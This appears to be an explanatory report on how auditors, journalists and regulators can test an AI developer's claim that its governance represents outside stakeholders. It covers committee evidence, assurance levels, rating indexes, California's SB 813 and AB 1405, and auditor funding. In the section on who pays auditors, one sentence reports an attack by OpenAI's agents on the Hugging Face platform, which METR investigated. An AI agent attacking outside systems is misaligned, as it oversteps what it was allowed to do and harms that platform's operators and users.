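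Former committee members are often better witnesses than current ones because they no longer risk losing their seats. They may still be bound by a confidentiality agreement, so the developer should release them in writing from any terms that would prevent them from answering. Auditors or regulators should also interview the people who prepare the committee's papers, because they know what management took out. They should ask groups without a seat whether they have ever tried to raise an issue with the committee.

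Anonymity is difficult on a small committee. If the report says that "a member concerned with jobs" felt ignored, everyone will know it was the union's member. It is safer to report a point only when records or a second person support it, or when the member who raised it gives permission.

An auditor who observes a meeting can see things that minutes leave out, such as who introduces each item and whether anyone answers an objection. But people behave better when an auditor is watching, so observing two or three meetings, including one called at short notice, is more informative than observing a single meeting the developer chose. The auditor can also compare the observed meetings with the minutes of earlier ones. If outside members speak for half of an observed meeting but the previous year's minutes barely mention them, the meeting was probably staged for the auditor.

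### Stating the conclusion

Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, an examiner can give reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is stronger, and the examiner states an opinion that the claim is fairly stated. For limited assurance, the examiner does less work and says only that nothing came to light to suggest that the claim is wrong. Readers often miss the difference, and they can't tell which level was given from a press release that says only "independently assured".

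In the example, the auditor finds the following.

| Criterion | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Independent majority | Contracts, fees, payments to employers | Met: five of nine |
| No category above a third | Membership list and agreed categories | Not met: employees hold 44% |
| Papers five working days ahead | Document logs | Met in all 20 sampled decisions; missed for three of six releases |
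| Independent members outnumber employees at release votes | Attendance and votes | Not met: three of six meetings had only two independent members |
| Written answers with reasons | Decision trail | Met for 18 of 20 recommendations |

The three failures on papers and attendance occurred at the same three meetings, which management called at a day's notice. The committee has a broad membership and works well on small matters, but employees controlled half of the decisions that the public is most likely to care about, which an average score would hide. An auditor could fairly conclude that the committee has an independent majority, but that the evidence contradicts the developer's claim that its governance reflects outside stakeholders in decisions on major releases.

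The auditor could give reasonable assurance on the seats but only limited assurance on most questions of influence, since no file shows everything a manager was thinking. If the developer refuses to hand over the minutes, the auditor should give no opinion on influence and say why. Accountants call this a disclaimer of opinion, as distinct from an adverse opinion, in which the auditor concludes that the claim is wrong.

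There is also a scale designed for AI companies, which a group of researchers proposed in January 2026. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, run from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The researchers argue that even the best outside assessments of AI use too little non-public information compared with audits in older industries, and that audits should cover the organisation as well as its models. Auditing the organisation matters here because testing a model doesn't show who sat on the committee that released it. The audit in the example would be near the bottom of the scale, because it covers one year and relies on the developer to hand over honest logs.

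### Working from public documents alone

Journalists, researchers and most members of the public will never see the minutes, but they can find out the members' names, main jobs and dates of service, and the body's formal powers. They can also check the rules on appointment and removal if the developer has published them, as Anthropic did when it filed its trust agreement. From this information they can count interest categories and work out voting power.

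They can't tell when the papers arrived, how anyone voted, whether the developer privately funds a member's laboratory, or what the developer planned to do before it heard from outsiders.

Public documents are therefore better at disproving the claim than at proving it. If the charter gives outside members no vote on a body that is supposed to control releases, or the membership list contains nobody from outside the industry, an auditor can reject the claim without interviewing anyone. If the list looks diverse, an outsider can conclude only that the composition is consistent with the claim.

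### Existing checklists

Several organisations have written questions that an auditor can use. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that drafts audit criteria for AI systems, expects a company to collect "diverse inputs and multi-stakeholder feedback" when it assesses a system's risks, and to keep evidence that it did so. This evidence helps an auditor trace stakeholders' influence, but collecting input does not give stakeholders a seat on a governance body.

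Marianna Ganapini and Enrico Panai's *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) covers systems that use personal data to steer children's behavior. It includes questions about the diversity of the company's ethics committee. An auditor who uses these questions should also ask in what respect the committee is diverse.

Sustainability reporting addresses stakeholder representation more directly. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) publishes the most widely used voluntary standards. Under its Disclosure 2-9, an organisation describes its highest governance body and that body's committees by independence, length of service, gender, under-represented social groups, relevant competencies and "stakeholder representation". Other disclosures cover whether the organisation considers stakeholders' views when nominating members, and which groups it engages with and why. Few other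 standards include stakeholder representation in board reporting. But GRI sets no minimum, so a company with no stakeholder representatives can comply by reporting that it has none.

Under the 2023 European Sustainability Reporting Standards, companies report the percentage of independent board members, the board's gender balance, and the representation of employees and other workers. They also report how they take stakeholders' views into account and whether they tell the board about those views. The EU has since moved to shorten the standards and exempt many companies, so an auditor has to check which version applies and whether the developer must report at all. Workers are a real interest category, and the standards cover their representation partly because several European countries give employees seats on company boards. The standards have no equivalent disclosure for users or people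 harmed by a product.

An auditor could build a decent questionnaire from these sources in an afternoon. The sources contain no pass mark, so the criteria in the example came from stock exchanges and ANSI.

### What outside raters score

The best-known public rating of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The July 2025 edition had six domains, including governance and accountability. One item in that domain, on company structure and mandate, covered whether a company's legal form lets it put safety ahead of profit, and the other items covered whistleblowing.

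The grades below use the American scale, on which an A is worth four points.

| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Governance and accountability, July 2025 | Overall, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | A− | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C− | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | D | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | C− | D (1.17) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D− | D (1.10) |
| Zhipu AI, later Z.ai | F (0.62) | D+ | D (1.12) |
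| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D+ | D (1.02) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Not rated | D− (0.98) |

For its safety frameworks domain, the index also used the work of SaferAI, a French nonprofit. SaferAI gives risk governance a quarter of its framework rating and divides it into six parts: decision-making (25%), advice and challenge (20%), audit (20%), oversight (20%), culture (10%) and transparency (5%). Half of the oversight score depends on having a board risk committee, and half on having a governing body outside the board, such as a trust. Having such a body therefore counts for 10% of the risk-governance score and 2.5% of the whole framework rating.

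None of these items measures the breadth of stakeholder representation. A trust of five retired bankers would earn the same points as one with members from unions and patient groups. Anthropic received an A− although neither its trust nor its board had anyone from labour or a users' organisation. The grade may well be deserved for what it measures, but a developer can't cite it as evidence that its governance reflects diverse stakeholders.

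The institute that issues the ratings has a position of its own too. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), it published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Strict ratings aren't necessarily biased, but readers should know about the letter.

### How California dropped the breadth test

California nearly wrote a test of breadth into law, but it would have applied to the certifiers of AI systems, not to developers.

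The version of SB 813 that the Senate committee examined in April 2025 would have let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". If one of them certified a model, the developer would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries the model caused. Each certifier would have faced a yearly audit of its board composition, resources and funding, and the representation of civil society in its work.

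The bill would have had the certifier audit itself and send the findings to the attorney general. It also set no threshold for independence from the AI industry, so a certifier with one consumer advocate on a board of twelve could have reported this and kept operating. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified, but the committee's staff were plainly sceptical.

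By June 2026, the proposal had shifted to a seven-member state commission that would set standards for AI auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The commission would have one seat each for a large AI business, a small AI business, an academic, civil society and workers. The attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board would hold the other two.

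The design was well balanced. If the two businesses count as one category and the two officials as another, the Blau index is 1 − 11/49, or 0.776, the effective number of categories is 4.45 out of a possible five, and no category holds more than a third of the seats. However, the governor would have chosen five of the seven members, so the unions and consumer groups would not have chosen their own representatives.

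The final law doesn't include the commission. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records four more rounds of amendments before both houses passed the bill on 30 August, and the governor signed it on 9 September. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. The agency must consult "as appropriate" with any of a list of groups that includes consumer, labour and civil society organisations, so it could leave those out. It must also convene working groups, but the only required members are AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

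The certifiers are now called independent verification organisations. The agency must consider their expertise, their conflicts of interest and their independence from the companies they assess. Each must report yearly on changes to its governance policies and to any funding that bears on its independence. The law doesn't cover who sits on their boards, and it doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations. A developer that hires one gets a weaker benefit than the 2025 bill offered, because an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

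The measure of breadth began as a weak self-audit, then became seven reserved seats, and ended as a consultation list. The final law is better on independence than the first version, under which certifiers would have assessed their own work, but it no longer addresses whose interests the checkers represent.

### AB 1405 and the governor's order

The governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq, auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer within the past 12 months.

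The rules on auditors going to work for a company they have audited are looser. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the official digests of successive versions of the bill. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final digest mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could apparently join the developer as soon as the audit ends.

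Whether this law covers an audit of a stakeholder claim may depend on where the developer made the claim. If the claim is in the safety framework that SB 53 requires the developer to publish and follow, an audit of its compliance is probably covered. If the claim appears only in a blog post, the audit probably isn't covered, and anyone could sell it. In either case, a developer that wants credible assurance should use a registered auditor. Members of the public will also be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the register.

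California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, brought the deadlines forward. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to open the register. The order also asked for advice on whether to station verifiers inside the large developers and require independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Verification of frameworks would matter most for stakeholder claims. If a developer promised outside members in its framework, a verifier would routinely check that promise, so checks would no longer depend on the attorney general deciding to look into it.

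The agency's November recommendations include licensing the verifiers. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they also include having verifiers give regulators their unredacted findings. The recommendations are not binding until legislators act.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the four experts who advised on the report. Three are professors, and the fourth is a former technology executive and White House official. By main occupation, the panel has 1.6 effective categories, far fewer than the commission that the legislature had dropped. A narrow panel is easier to defend because its job was to answer questions about feasibility, but a state that lets auditors judge breadth might want a broader panel.

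### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, which has four layers. Companies agree to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". They also agree to have "an independent committee of the board of directors" provide oversight, receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

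The text quoted there doesn't define "independent". Under a test like Nasdaq's, three investors with large stakes could form the committee. Only directors can sit on it, so a union or consumer group can't join unless the company first gives it a board seat. The auditor checks whether technical controls work as intended, and a developer can fully meet that commitment without anyone checking which stakeholders are represented.

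Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord isn't a law and creates neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. In December, signatories promised to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Some auditors may therefore start before the minimum standards exist, and could help write the criteria they later apply.

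Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body, and the obvious test is whether it meets ANSI's cap. If developers hold most of the votes, the industry would be writing the rules for judging its own governance, and an auditor could follow those rules exactly and still judge that governance too favorably.

| Measure | Who checks | What it asks about breadth | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, 2025 version | The certifier audits itself | Yearly audit of its board and of civil society's role; no threshold | Not enacted |
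| SB 813, June 2026 version | Auditors, under standards from a commission of seven | Reserved seats on the commission | Not enacted |
| SB 813 as signed | Verification organisations that a state agency designates | Consultation only | Voluntary for developers |
| AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Nothing; independence rules only | Binding on auditors from 2029 |
| White House accord | An auditor the company works with | Nothing; an "independent" board committee | Voluntary |

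### Who pays the auditor

In most of these schemes, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. SB 813 allows payment at market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The credits paid for a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. METR still published an unflattering account, but few nonprofits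 could do such work without help from the company under investigation.

The best evidence on auditor pay comes from a two-year experiment by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally, these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution.

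California's November report suggests that the state consider a similar system, in which officials assign evaluations instead of companies choosing their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. The Gujarat results support both ideas, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. It is also harder for a second inspector to recheck whether a committee listened to its union member than to remeasure a chimney's emissions. Repeat checks would work for seat counts, attendance and the dates on documents, which is a reason to base the criteria on these items where possible.

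### Access

An independent auditor is of little use without access. OpenAI gives its four embedded assessors fairly generous access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. But all of these concern models and safeguards. The published assignments don't include the safety committee's minutes or its members' contracts, so OpenAI couldn't reasonably cite the assessments as a check on its governance.

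Anthropic proposed its own terms for outside evaluation in June 2026, in a policy framework that the Assembly committee quotes. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report, question the company and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise write what they liked. The same terms would suit a governance audit if evaluators saw unredacted minutes, papers and votes instead of the risk report. It is unclear whether a developer that accepts these terms for its risk report would also accept them for a governance audit.

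### The auditors' own narrow base

An auditor can be independent of the developer and still have a narrow view. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been criticised for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI safety. Such ties don't make a technical test wrong, but they matter more when the auditor decides which groups count as stakeholders, because people who worry mostly about catastrophes may give less thought to a call-centre worker's job.

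If government officials assigned the auditors, companies would have less influence over them, but politicians might have more. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US centre for AI safety, a formally independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

A practical remedy is to ask the auditor the same questions that are put to the developer: who sits on its board, who funds it, and which interests are not represented. The 2025 version of SB 813 included these questions but had the wrong party answer them. A technical evaluator could also share the work with people who know labour or consumer issues.

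*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), by David Manheim and colleagues, argues that a growing number of inconsistent standards can do harm, because companies can ignore them or choose among them, and that a permanent board should write and update the audit methods. Congress created a comparable body for American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, in 2002 after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and exactly two of its five members must be or have been certified public accountants. This lets the profession explain its work without controlling the vote. An AI audit board could copy that rule for people from AI companies and auditing firms, and let unions, consumer groups and universities nominate the other members.
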